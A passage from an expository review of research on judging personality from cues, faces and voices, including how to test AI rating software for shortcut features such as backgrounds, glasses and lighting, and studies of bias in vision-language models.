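so even a perfect judge would gain very little from the other three. With equal weights and four cues, the weaker ones help only if each is more than a third as valid as the best. But if all four correlated at .20 with lying, their sum would reach .40, and a judge who used only one would lose half of the available accuracy.

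Whether judges should integrate cues depends on how validity is spread among them. In Verschuere and colleagues' statements, one cue, detail, was far better than most, and the judges who ignored the rest did best. This is a counterexample to the general claim that accurate judgement rests on integrating cues. Detail was also an overall impression of one aspect of what somebody said, rather than a micro-cue, because Verschuere and colleagues defined it partly by how complete, concrete and striking the whole message seemed. When they had people rate videos for looking away instead, the ratings barely differed between liars and honest speakers. Relying on a single cue therefore depends on knowing which one to pick.

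The rule may also fail outside this setting. The speakers lied because a researcher told them to, and a liar who learned the rule could invent more details. There may also be no single cue good enough for judging personality. If several cues to extraversion are about equally valid, for example, a judge who can combine them properly should be more accurate using them together.

### Why people combine cues badly

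Employers and universities usually have test scores, grades and interview ratings for each applicant, and somebody has to turn them into a decision. Neumann and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of doing this. In holistic combination, the decision maker weighs the information in their head. In mechanical combination, a rule gives each piece of information an explicit weight. The rule can be as simple as adding up a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights.

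Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled studies that compared combining information by formula with combining it by human judgement. Predictions were consistently less accurate when people used their judgement, even when they were experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the average correlation was .28 with expert judgement and .44 with a formula, an improvement of more than 50%.

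An expert who judges "holistically" in this sense may have studied every score in the file, rather than going by a first impression. The formula replaces the step from the scores to the verdict, where several things can go wrong.

People are inconsistent in how much weight they give the same cue. An interviewer may count a hesitant answer heavily against the first candidate and hardly at all against the fifth, perhaps because she is tired or because the fourth candidate was worse. In the lie-detection figures, making the judges consistent would have raised their accuracy far more than correcting the weight they gave each cue.

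People also find it hard to allow for overlap between cues, so they may count the same evidence twice. They rarely find out when they have given a cue the wrong weight. An employer, for example, sees how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done.

Observing cues, unlike adding them up, often requires understanding what the behaviour means. A person can tell at once that a question was friendly and not nosy, or that a story is full of detail. A formula can't use such a cue until a person or some software has scored it. It therefore makes sense for judges to score each cue separately and for a rule to add up the scores. Verschuere and colleagues' interviewers did something close to this. They judged the amount of detail, and a fixed cut-off then determined who was believed.

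A fixed rule can miss exceptions. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started the modern debate about formulas in the 1950s, gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula could give a high probability that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A configural judge would claim to see such exceptions all the time, and some of them are real. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions, and end up less accurate than if they had always followed the formula.

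## Judging from faces and voices

People easily form impressions of personality from a passport photograph, which can't show someone glancing away, nodding or shifting in their seat, and from a telephone call, which hides the face. If Kang and colleagues are right that accuracy depends on small pieces of behaviour, strangers should judge personality inaccurately from a photograph of an expressionless face, because the person in it is doing almost nothing.

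Faces also matter to the argument about whole impressions because psychologists can test whether people see a face as a whole or as a set of parts.

### Seeing a face as a whole

The best-known test is the composite-face task. Young and colleagues joined the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's and asked people to name the celebrity on top. *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* recounts that people found this very hard, although nothing in the top half had changed. The two halves seem to merge into a new face. Researchers often add a condition in which they slide the halves apart sideways, which weakens the merging and makes the top half easier to judge by itself.

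Two other tests use a similar idea. Turning a photograph upside down keeps every feature but makes the face harder to recognise, which suggests people rely on the upright arrangement as well as the features. In the part-whole task, people learn faces and then try to recognise a single feature, such as a nose, either alone or in the face it came from. They usually do better with the whole face. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational” in the Face Perception Literature* lists evidence that people also use whole-face processing to judge age, gender and race. It reports no composite effect for dogs or the fronts of cars.

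Todorov, Loehr and Oosterhof, in *The obligatory nature of holistic processing of faces in social judgments*, used the composite task to study impressions, asking people to judge one half of a face and ignore the other. People rated the same half more positively when the other half came from a trustworthy-looking face than from an untrustworthy-looking one. The effect was much smaller when the faces were upside down or the halves didn't line up. People still had some control, since the half they were asked to judge influenced their ratings more than the other half did.

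A composite effect doesn't show that the judgement is configural, in the sense that one cue changes the meaning of another. Suppose a judge gives a weight of .7 to the half of the face she is judging and .3 to the half she should ignore. On a nine-point scale, she will rate a neutral half worth 5 at 5.6 next to a trustworthy half worth 7, and at 4.4 next to an untrustworthy half worth 3. She shows a clear composite effect, but she is only averaging, as Anderson's judge does with adjectives. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* draws a related distinction between the view that holistic processing fuses the parts of a face into a single object and the view that people have learned to pay attention to the whole of an upright face and can't switch the habit off.

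A researcher has to vary both halves of a face to find out whether they interact. *Is Facial Attractiveness Judgment Holistic?* summarises experiments that did this for attractiveness and found very little interaction. Ratings of a whole face were close to a weighted combination of separate judgements of the two halves, with more weight on the upper half. When people rated only one half, the other half had no influence, which conflicts with the result for trustworthiness. People evidently can take in a whole face at once, but they may be doing little more than combining separate judgements of its parts.

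People may not need normal whole-face processing to form a normal impression. In *Normal face-based judgements of social characteristics despite severely impaired holistic face processing*, Quadflieg, Todorov and colleagues (2012) tested PS, a woman who had lost the ability to recognise faces (acquired prosopagnosia). She was markedly impaired at combining the parts of a face to identify someone. Yet her ratings of strangers' aggression, attractiveness, confidence, intelligence, sociability and trustworthiness were within the normal range, and only her ratings of dominance were unusual.

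PS is one patient, and the normal range is wide enough that a moderate difference could go undetected. She may also have kept some other way of combining features that is useless for telling people apart but good enough for forming impressions. Still, her case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a facial impression must be a gestalt. It isn't evidence about accuracy, because "normal" here means similar to other people's ratings, and those could all be wrong.

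### Why speed and agreement are not accuracy

People form these impressions quickly. In five experiments, Willis and Todorov's *First impressions* (2006) varied how long people saw unfamiliar faces before judging their attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Judgements after a tenth of a second correlated highly with other people's judgements made without a time limit, and longer exposures didn't significantly raise the correlations. A later review by Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) reports that people need at least 34 milliseconds to form an impression, and that impressions stop changing after about 200 milliseconds.

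Willis and Todorov compared quick judgements of faces with unhurried ones, not with the people's actual characters. Their results therefore show that a glance is enough to form the impression people would form with more time. If a longer look at a face reveals nothing about honesty, a quick judgement of honesty can match the unhurried one perfectly and be just as uninformative.

Agreement has a similar weakness. One explanation for why people agree is overgeneralisation, which Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*. People need to notice smiles, because a smile is a clue to what someone is feeling or about to do. They are so alert to smiles that they also respond to faces that merely resemble smiling ones. A man whose mouth turns up at the corners when his face is at rest may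 strike most strangers as warm. They would agree because they are all sensitive to smiles, whether or not he is warm.

Over and Cook describe a dispute among psychologists over whether some of the links people make between faces and traits are innate. Whether the links are innate or learned, people could agree about a face and still be wrong, since they can inherit a bias or learn one from the same films and picture books.

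The agreement is also weaker than it sounds. Jaeger and colleagues cite research in which the face being judged explained only 10% to 25% of the variation in trait ratings. The rest came from differences between judges, including their individual reactions to particular faces.

### How accurate facial impressions are

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) combines the evidence on trustworthiness in two meta-analyses. Across faces, perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at .14, which corresponds to about 57 correct decisions in 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

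The other meta-analysis compared perceivers' accuracy with chance and found an effect of .27. This is not the correlation between one person's ratings and the truth. Perceivers did better with aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than with agreeableness, criminality, honesty or fairness with money. Foo and colleagues concluded that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility". People use facial impressions anyway. For example, Sutherland and Young (2022) note that a trustworthy-looking face can predict whether someone gets a loan online.

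Jaeger and colleagues ran two unusually large tests of whether people can judge the Big Five traits from faces. The first used photographs of 140 women from a German university, taken against a white background with a neutral expression. 223 students at a Dutch university each rated 20 of the women on all five traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the women's own answers to a questionnaire. To motivate the students, they offered a €50 voucher for the most accurate ratings.

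The ratings had almost no relation to the questionnaires. When a woman scored herself one point higher on a five-point scale, the students rated her .01 points higher on average. Averaging the students' ratings didn't help either:

| Trait | Agreement between single raters (range over seven sets of photographs) | Average rating with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .14 to .28 | −.01 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 to .22 | .09 |
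| Extraversion | .16 to .25 | −.08 |
| Agreeableness | .10 to .22 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism (scored as emotional stability) | .08 to .27 | .04 |

About 32 students rated each woman. If two students' ratings correlate at .20, the average of 32 students' ratings has a reliability of .89 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The students therefore had a stable shared opinion about which women looked extraverted, but it was unrelated to how extraverted the women said they were. Under Kenny's model, the ceiling for such a panel is .36, but for extraversion in these photographs it seems to have been about zero.

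With 140 women, the 95% confidence interval for extraversion runs from about −.24 to .09, which excludes the .22 that Connelly and Ones found for single strangers judging from all sorts of material. The interval for conscientiousness reaches .25, so a modest link there remains possible. Jaeger and colleagues also report Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit "no accuracy" and "some accuracy". These favoured no accuracy by factors of several hundred for the individual ratings, but only 3 to 5 for the averaged ratings. The smaller figures are probably the better guide, since asking more students about the same 140 faces can't show how accurate judgements of other faces would be.

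In a second, easier test, Jaeger and colleagues showed 423 Americans pairs of neutral faces and asked which person was more extraverted. The 1,260 pairs were made from the faces of 280 men and women. The Americans chose correctly 51.1% of the time, which was just significantly better than chance (*p* = .049). If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of only about .03, whereas a correlation of .22 would have produced about 57%. The Americans did no better when the two people's extraversion scores were very different, although those pairs should have been easier if faces revealed extraversion.

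Low accuracy would matter less if people knew when to trust their judgements. After each choice, the Americans could keep ten coins or bet them, double or nothing, on being right. Their choices were no more accurate when they bet than when they didn't, and people who bet more often weren't better judges.

Participants finished with 912.6 coins on average, significantly more than the 900 expected from betting at random on choices that are right half the time. This doesn't necessarily show any insight, because someone who is right 51.1% of the time and bets at random on about half of 90 choices should gain about 11 coins, nearly all of the difference.

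The Americans expected to be right on 63% of the pairs, and 84% of them overestimated how well they had done. This confidence seems common. In surveys that Jaeger and colleagues cite, around half of the Dutch students and American online workers thought they could learn something about a stranger's personality from a passport photo.

Earlier studies had given more mixed results. In some, researchers blended the faces of people who scored high on a trait into one portrait and the faces of people who scored low into another. In all the studies of this kind that Jaeger and colleagues found, people could tell which portrait came from the more agreeable people, but in none could they do the same for openness. However, many of the portraits blended only a few faces, and seeing two portraits side by side exaggerates differences that nobody would notice on the street. Even if the groups do differ,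 the difference may be too small to help anyone judge one person.

Nobody has found a convincing facial cue that would let people judge personality accurately. The ratio of a face's width to its height once looked promising as a sign of aggressiveness and other traits, but many of the reported links disappeared in larger samples. People might also grow into the character that others read in their faces, as Ambady and Rosenthal suggested for baby-faced adults. If so, unrelated people who look nearly identical should have similar personalities, but Jaeger and colleagues report that studies of such lookalikes found little sign of this similarity.

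### Different photographs of one person

Most research on faces uses one photograph per person, so it is easy to mistake an impression of the picture for one of the person. For *Misleading first impressions* (2014), Todorov and Porter collected several photographs of each person and had people rate them on traits such as extraversion, competence, meanness and trustworthiness. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Same Face, Many First Impressions*, the pictures were straight-on headshots in similar light and differed slightly in expression. Ratings varied at least as much between photographs of the same person as between different people.

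Some of the change comes from expression. In 2017, Sutherland, Young and Rhodes used photographs of people posing with happy, angry, fearful, disgusted, sad and neutral faces, taken from the front, in three-quarter view and in profile. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence in Cognition and its Disorders' *Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions*, expression affected impressions as much as the person's identity did, while the angle made little difference. The posed emotions probably exaggerate the variation a little, because few people look disgusted in the photographs they use online. But ratings also shifted across Todorov and Porter's photographs, which varied much less in expression.

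Because strangers' impressions of a person vary from picture to picture, a single photograph is weaker evidence of a trait than many photographs are. If half of the variation in strangers' averaged ratings comes from the person and half from the particular picture, the correlation between impression and trait will be lower for one picture than for many. A correlation of .30 after averaging over many pictures of each person would fall to .30 × √.50, or about .21, with only one.

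In *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), nearly 700 students went on three-minute speed dates and rated their partners. Other people rated passport-style photographs of the same students. The photograph ratings explained 11% of the variation in individual partners' ratings of attractiveness and 9% for athleticism. For extraversion, they explained 3% in women and had no significant relation in men. They didn't significantly predict impressions of kindness, humour, anxiety, ambition or organisation in either sex.

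Individual partners' ratings are erratic, which lowers all these percentages. But that applies to attractiveness too, so it can't explain why the percentages for the other traits were so much lower. Three minutes of conversation apparently replaced most of the impression strangers had formed from the face. The 3% for extraversion in women may also partly reflect looks, because women whose photographs were rated more attractive were also rated more extraverted (*r* = .57).

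Lee and colleagues' result for attractiveness does not really conflict with the view that such ratings describe the image and not the person, though they think it challenges that view. They photographed everybody the same way, with a neutral expression and the same lighting, which removed much of the variation that Todorov and Porter had studied.

### Bone structure, expression and grooming

A face can provide several kinds of evidence about personality. A neutral photograph shows bone structure and skin, which the person mostly didn't choose. Jaeger and colleagues' results suggest that these features reveal almost nothing about the Big Five.

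An ordinary snapshot also reflects things people do, such as smiling, tilting their heads, putting on makeup and choosing which picture to post. Jaeger and colleagues review studies of such pictures and find the best evidence of accurate judgement for extraversion. Strangers judged it with some accuracy from photographs in which people chose their own expression and from selfies people had submitted, although one study of social media profile photographs found no accuracy. Results for the other four traits varied between studies. Strangers also judged personality more accurately from Naumann's full-body photographs when people chose their own pose and expression.

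These results support Kang and colleagues' emphasis on behaviour better than their emphasis on small events. A haircut results from something a person did, but it doesn't happen at a particular second. Grooming can also mislead, as a single smile can, for example when somebody has dressed for a photographer.

In a photograph, a smile can be impossible to distinguish from a mouth that naturally turns up, though only the smile is behaviour. A few seconds of video are usually enough to tell them apart, because a smile fades. This is a good reason to ask a judge to identify moments of change. A rating based on a mouth that looks the same throughout the clip may be an overgeneralisation from anatomy.

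### Loudness and extraversion

Vocal cues can similarly be divided into anatomy and behaviour. Pitch depends partly on the length and thickness of the vocal folds, whereas loudness is mostly behaviour.

In *Personality inference from voice quality*, Scherer (1978) tested what listeners can learn about personality from the sound of a voice alone. He used recordings of 24 American men who had taken part in simulated jury discussions. He cut 20 seconds of each man's speech into pieces and rearranged them, which made the words unintelligible and removed most of the rhythm, pauses and intonation. Nine women rated the men's personalities from the rearranged clips, with a cash prize for the most accurate. Scherer measured accuracy against ratings by three acquaintances of each man.

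Scherer used a fuller lens model than most researchers. Six phoneticians rated the voices on technical qualities such as vocal effort, and ten untrained listeners described how the voices sounded. He could then check whether a cue was valid, whether untrained listeners heard it, and whether the judges used it.

For extraversion, the results supported every link from trait to voice to judgement. Men whose acquaintances called them extraverted spoke with more vocal effort (*r* = .43). Untrained listeners heard the difference, mainly as loudness and sharpness, and the judges rated men who sounded this way as more extraverted. Extraversion was the only trait for which the judges' ratings significantly matched the criterion.

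The judges' ratings of emotional stability, by contrast, weren't significantly accurate, although stable men also spoke with more vocal effort (*r* = .41) and varied their loudness more (*r* = .42). In Funder's terms, the cues seem to have been relevant and available, but the judges failed to detect them or to utilise them correctly, as could happen if they had the wrong idea of what a stable person sounds like.

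With only 24 speakers, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant. Scherer tested eight vocal qualities against five traits. Chance alone would make about two of those 40 correlations significant, and four were. One of them linked extraversion with a nasal voice, a finding that needs further evidence before anyone relies on it. Extraversion's link with loudness is more believable, because it makes sense and the listeners' accuracy gives it some independent support. *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?* (Stern, Schild and colleagues, 2021) cites, alongside Scherer's study, two others that also suggest listeners can judge extraversion or emotional stability from voices with some accuracy.

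Scherer's experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that accurate ratings rest on micro-cues. He had removed any pauses or changes of tone that his judges could have located in the original conversation, and loudness was a quality of the whole recording. A judge could therefore have rated the man's extraversion accurately without being able to identify a moment that revealed it.

### One word and many listeners

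Listeners also form impressions from much less than 20 seconds of speech. In *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) played 64 recordings of the word "hello", each under a second long, to 320 people. Each listener rated the voices on one of ten traits. On average, listeners agreed about which voices sounded trustworthy, dominant and so on. The researchers were interested in how people form such impressions, whether or not they are right, and didn't treat this agreement as accuracy.

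A longer recording may not change the impression much. The University of Glasgow's *First impressions count, new speech research suggests* reports that in a later experiment with 60 Scottish voices and 181 listeners, people drew similar conclusions from a single word and a full sentence. As with faces, early and later impressions may match only because people kept using the same cue.

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, studied the differences between raters that averages hide. In the first of their two experiments, each person rated 84 voices or 84 faces twice on a single quality, such as age or friendliness. Repeating the ratings distinguishes personal taste from carelessness, because a listener who finds a husky voice friendly both times has a real preference, even if nobody shares it.

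The voice recordings were two words long, lasting about 0.8 seconds, and the faces appeared for the same time. For obvious qualities, such as a speaker's gender and age, most of the consistent variation in ratings was shared between listeners, but for trustworthiness, friendliness and competence, personal taste mattered about as much as shared opinion. Impressions of voices were less consistent overall than impressions of faces.

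### Pitch and personality

Stern and colleagues studied voices without asking anybody to judge them. They combined eleven earlier datasets, which held recordings of 2,217 people in total reading a passage, counting to ten, speaking vowels or introducing themselves. They used software to measure each voice's pitch and compared it with the speaker's self-reported personality, allowing for age and sex.

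People with lower voices described themselves as more dominant (−.27) and more extraverted (−.23). Weaker evidence suggested that they were less neurotic and more open. Pitch had no clear relation to agreeableness or conscientiousness. These results partly conflict with what listeners assume, since Stern and colleagues review earlier research in which people heard high voices as less agreeable.

The −.23 is the change in extraversion for each standard deviation of pitch, not the correlation a listener would have to work with. Stern and colleagues calculated that standard deviation across men and women together. The sexes differ in pitch by about five times the spread within either sex, so the combined spread is about √(1 + 2.5²), or 2.7, times as large. Among people of the same sex, someone whose voice is one standard deviation lower than average would therefore be only about .23 / 2.7, or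 .09, standard deviations more extraverted. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that pitch is a poor guide to any one speaker's extraversion.

The link may also reflect dominance more than extraversion. The two traits overlap, and when Stern and colleagues controlled for dominance, the figure for extraversion fell from −.23 to −.07. They couldn't test Scherer's main cue, because they had set all the recordings to the same loudness before measuring them.

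*Does pitch make for an extraverted voice?* recorded 448 strangers talking in groups, a more natural setting, and found no compelling evidence that pitch indicates extraversion. If the true correlation within each sex is only about .09, a study of this size would have roughly an even chance of detecting it, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that listeners shouldn't infer much from pitch.

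### Comparing the media

For extraversion, where the evidence is best, agreement between individual strangers falls as they see and hear less. Connelly and Ones's review found lower agreement for visual material alone (.30) than for visual material with sound, and Jaeger and colleagues found only .16 to .25 for expressionless faces. Some agreement remains even when accuracy has almost disappeared, because strangers with no behaviour to go by still share ideas about what people with certain looks are like.

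Ambady and Rosenthal's meta-analysis seems to contradict this. They compared predictions from the face, the body, speech and tone of voice, and found that accuracy was unrelated to the channel used. However, they had set out to review observations of expressive behaviour, so judges had some behaviour to observe in every channel. A moving face and a talking voice may be about equally informative, while a motionless face is much less informative. Many of the outcomes were also lies or clinical conditions, which may show in different channels from traits.

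The type of material also mattered little to accuracy in Connelly and Ones's review, perhaps for the same reason, since "visual material" can include a silent film of somebody telling a story as well as a passport photo. The important difference is probably whether the person is doing anything that depends on the trait, not whether the judge is watching or listening.

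## Testing what an AI's rating depends on

Suppose a candidate records her interview answers in front of a full bookshelf, and an AI model rates her as highly conscientious. The rating may depend on her careful answers or on the books. The bookshelf would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't evidence of the trait. If people with books behind them tended to score high in the training clips, the model can use the books and still look accurate on new clips of the same kind.

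A researcher can test whether an AI's rating depends on the bookshelf by replacing the bookshelf, leaving everything else alone and asking for a new rating. This intervention test uses the same logic as Chertoff and Mesler's fidgeting experiment with human judges. People remember a candidate they have already rated, but a model normally has no memory of earlier sessions, so it can rate the same woman with and without the books in separate sessions.

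### Changing one thing at a time

The researcher needs several recordings of each person, preferably from different days and places. She makes altered copies of each recording, with one change per copy, and has the model rate them all. The effect of a change on one recording is

*d* = rating of the altered copy − rating of the original

The researcher should average *d* twice, once with its sign and once without. A new background might raise half of the ratings by a point and lower the other half by a point. The signed average would then be zero, although every rating depended on the background. The unsigned average would detect these shifts, but it also counts random variation, because a model can give different answers to the same clip. She should therefore also have the model rate the unaltered clips repeatedly, and look for shifts larger than this usual variation.

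The size of a shift is only meaningful relative to how much people's ratings differ. If ratings of conscientiousness have a standard deviation of .50 and a bookshelf adds .20, the shift is .40 standard deviations. That would move a candidate from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it.

| Change | What a large shift in the rating would suggest |
|---|---|
| Different background | The rating depends on the room as well as the person |
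| Glasses added or removed | It depends on a stereotype, or on who wore glasses in the training data |
| Dimmer light | It depends on picture quality, or the behaviour has become hard to see |
| Head or camera at another angle | It depends on how the angle changes the apparent shape of the face |
| Sound removed | It depends on the voice or the words (adding a transcript would help separate them) |
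| One gesture removed | It depends on the gesture, which may or may not be good evidence |

A rating that stays the same is harder to interpret. A man who leans in, nods and smiles may still get a high rating for warmth after the researcher removes one nod, because the other cues are enough. A smile may also matter only when the person is looking at somebody, as in the configural formula for warmth. To detect this, the researcher has to compare the ratings with both the smile and the eye contact, with only the smile, with only the eye contact, and with neither.

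An intervention test is better than a correlation for measuring how much an AI's rating depends on a cue, but it doesn't measure the cue's validity. If removing a woman's nods lowers her rating for agreeableness, the rating depended on her nods, whether or not nodding is a sign of agreeableness.

Several recordings of each person help show whether a rating reflects the person or the occasion. If a model rates a woman 4.5 in her office and 3 in her kitchen, at least one rating is a poor guide to what she is generally like. Consistent ratings are only limited evidence that the model is judging her personality, because it may be responding to glasses she wears in both rooms.

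The researcher should also compare the AI with a simple model that knows only each person's age, sex and ethnicity. Suppose that the AI's ratings correlate at .25 with self-reports, the simple model's predictions correlate at .20 with self-reports, and the two sets of predictions correlate at .60 with each other. The AI's correlation with self-reports, after controlling for the simple model, is

(.25 − .60 × .20) / √((1 − .60²)(1 − .20²)) ≈ .17

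About a third of the original correlation is gone. If none of it were left, the AI's ratings would have given the researcher no more information about anyone than their demographic group did.

### Altered faces and unnatural images

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They tested CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and compared its scores for captions such as "a photo of a friendly person" with its scores for neutral captions. Their 18,000 pictures came from 100 artificial faces. Each face had six versions, one for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes, and each version varied in age, smile, lighting and head angle.

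Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. These influences are easy to confuse in ordinary photographs. For example, if young people smile more for the camera, a model that responds only to smiles will seem to favour them. But sex, age and ethnicity also affected the scores when everything else stayed the same, and the scores for Black women were often extreme.

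The results for lighting show why a researcher should test both ends of a trait. Across lighting conditions, scores for positive and negative captions rose and fell together (*r* = .93). Flat lighting raised the scores for unflattering captions as well as flattering ones, so a researcher who had tested only "friendly" might have wrongly concluded that it makes people look friendlier. Hausladen and colleagues think lighting mainly affects how easily CLIP can interpret a face.

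The faces are artificial, so CLIP might respond to them differently than to real people. The creators of the faces had nine people check each altered attribute, and Hausladen and colleagues found that six summary statistics were similar for the artificial faces and two collections of real photographs. However, Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the ethnic and gender groups, which could explain a little of the apparent bias.

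Another approach is to edit real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes instructions for an image editor to change the apparent ethnicity and sex of a face while keeping the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. A model then has to choose between two versions of the same photograph to answer questions about income, education and safety. Because it must choose one, a slight preference can look the same as a strong one. Numerical ratings would better show how strong the preference is.

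Editing can also leave traces, such as a blurred edge around a pair of glasses or a jump where somebody cut out a gesture, and these traces may affect the rating. To test for this, the researcher can make a sham edit, in which she digitally adds the glasses, removes them again and checks whether the rating has changed. She can also avoid editing traces by filming an actor with and without real glasses, but the two performances won't be identical.

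### The dispute over sexual orientation

The best-known argument about shortcuts in face-reading software concerned sexual orientation, which is not a personality trait. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of software they had trained on photographs from a dating site. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, reports that the software scored .81 for men and .71 for women, while human judges scored .61 and .54. The score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen gay person above a randomly chosen straight person, so guessing would score .50. Using only the outline of the face, the software scored .75 for men. Wang and Kosinski thought grooming was unlikely to explain this result, and took it as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

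Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the software could be using glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle. The angle of a selfie can make the chin look larger and the nose shorter, so even an outline of the face doesn't reflect anatomy alone. According to Leuner, they also found that eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle, with no photograph, scored .70 for women, almost the same as the software's .71.

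Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 new dating photographs and added a version that used only heavily blurred pictures:

| Information used | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| The cropped photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| A heavily blurred photograph | 63% | 72% |

A heavily blurred photograph keeps the main colours of the face and its immediate background but loses the fine detail. It worked as well for this task as the positions of the features. Software can therefore do well without measuring anyone's jaw, so accuracy alone doesn't support the hormone theory.

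Leuner's tests gave less support to the critics' own suggestions. Head angle didn't correlate with sexual orientation in the new data, and the software still worked after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. Leuner also ran the software on the critics' self-portraits, in which they had changed their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle, and the predicted label didn't change. This last test is weak because it involved very few people and a label can stay the same even when the score behind it changes a lot.

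Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, pointed out that many of the people in the photographs wanted others to recognise their orientation. Wang and Kosinski had speculated that brighter faces might reflect hormone levels, but gay men might just edit their profile pictures more. Using five photographs per person raised the software's score for men to .91, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a person's style of dress or photo editing can be as consistent across photographs as their bone structure.

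Gelman and colleagues also showed that a balanced test can mislead. About half the people in the dating sample were gay. If 4% of a population is gay, and software correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, only 27% of those it labels gay will be gay. The same arithmetic would apply if an employer used software to screen for a rare level of a trait.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

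In February 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published an intervention test of software that the Munich company Retorio sold for scoring job applicants on the Big Five from short videos. The journalists had an actress give the same answers in different outfits, and her scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. Scores also changed when the journalists edited a bookshelf into the background of a video. The edited background is the stronger evidence, because the applicant's words, voice and movements were identical.

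Retorio replied, in essence, that such things influence interviewers too. This is a poor defence of software presented as measuring what an applicant is like, though it would be a reasonable one for software that predicts apparent personality.

The American company HireVue once promised employers "excellent insight" into applicants' personality traits and other qualities from video, according to a 2025 presentation by Guenzel and colleagues. A month before the German test, HireVue announced that it no longer analysed faces. It explained that for most jobs, visual analysis was much less related to performance than applicants' language was. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, put recruitment software under special rules.

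### Learning human first impressions

A model can acquire human stereotypes without any training in personality, because the pictures and captions it learns from contain them. In *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports that Robin Kramer tested ChatGPT on pairs of photographs of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. People had rated the faces very high or very low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness, and ChatGPT agreed with their ratings on more than 85% of 360 pairs.

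These pairs were easy to judge. When ChatGPT rated the attractiveness of 40 individual faces, its ratings correlated at .52 with the average ratings of 63 people and at about .36 with a single person's ratings. When it rated the same faces on two occasions, its two sets of ratings correlated at .64, compared with .74 for people. Because its ratings vary between occasions, an intervention test on a model like this needs repeated ratings.

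Kramer also reported a halo effect, in which attractive people seem to have other good qualities. ChatGPT was shown pairs of faces in which it had already chosen the more attractive one, and it then chose who looked more intelligent, sociable or confident. According to Dolan's description, it picked the more attractive face for at least one of the three qualities in 92.5% of the comparisons. That is only five percentage points above chance, because three coin tosses would produce at least one such choice 87.5% of the time. The percentage of all choices that favoured the more attractive face would be a better measure.

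To look for racial bias, Kramer paired the highest-rated faces from one group with the lowest-rated faces from another. ChatGPT chose the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs. Only a very strong bias could have overcome differences that large, and Kramer accepts that the test could have missed subtler bias. Changing the apparent ethnicity of one face would be a more sensitive test.

In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) had three models, all since superseded, rate 120 faces on 13 traits. People's ratings of faces mostly reflect two broad impressions, roughly how trustworthy and how dominant a face looks. The models' ratings had the same two main dimensions. The first matched human ratings from eleven world regions almost perfectly (.97 or .98), but the second, at .65 to .79, fell short of the usual standard for similarity. The comparison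 needs checking, because these figures are nearly identical across the three models in every region even though the models' ratings were not.

These studies measured agreement with people, not accuracy. A model that perfectly copied people's impressions of neutral faces would be as inaccurate as Jaeger and colleagues found people to be.

### Personality scores from 96,000 photographs

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used software to extract Big Five scores from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates. They found that these scores, which they call the Photo Big 5, predict pay, job changes and promotion. They also report that people earn more when their scores fit the demands of their occupation.

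The software's developers trained it to predict people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, rather than strangers' impressions, from photographs they had submitted of themselves. By the 2025 draft of the paper, the training data covered 128,453 people. In a validation sample, the software's scores correlated with self-reports at .14 to .36, mostly above .20. Connelly and Ones's figures for individual strangers run from .08 to .22, so the software seems to do somewhat better than a stranger.

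However, people who submit their own photographs also choose the camera, lighting, haircut and expression, so the validation figures don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the face itself. Age may also contribute to the accuracy, because adults tend to become more conscientious as they get older and software can estimate age from a photograph. Sex is less of a concern, since the developers trained separate models for men and women. Testing the software on standardised photographs like those in Jaeger and colleagues' studies would help show how much the accuracy depends on people's choices about their photographs.

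Guenzel and colleagues ran one intervention test. In laboratory photographs with similar hair and lighting, the scores were stable whether people smiled or looked neutral. This rules out smiling as a shortcut, but it also means the scores depend largely on things other than this behaviour, which makes them a poor example of Kang and colleagues' idea of judging by small cues.

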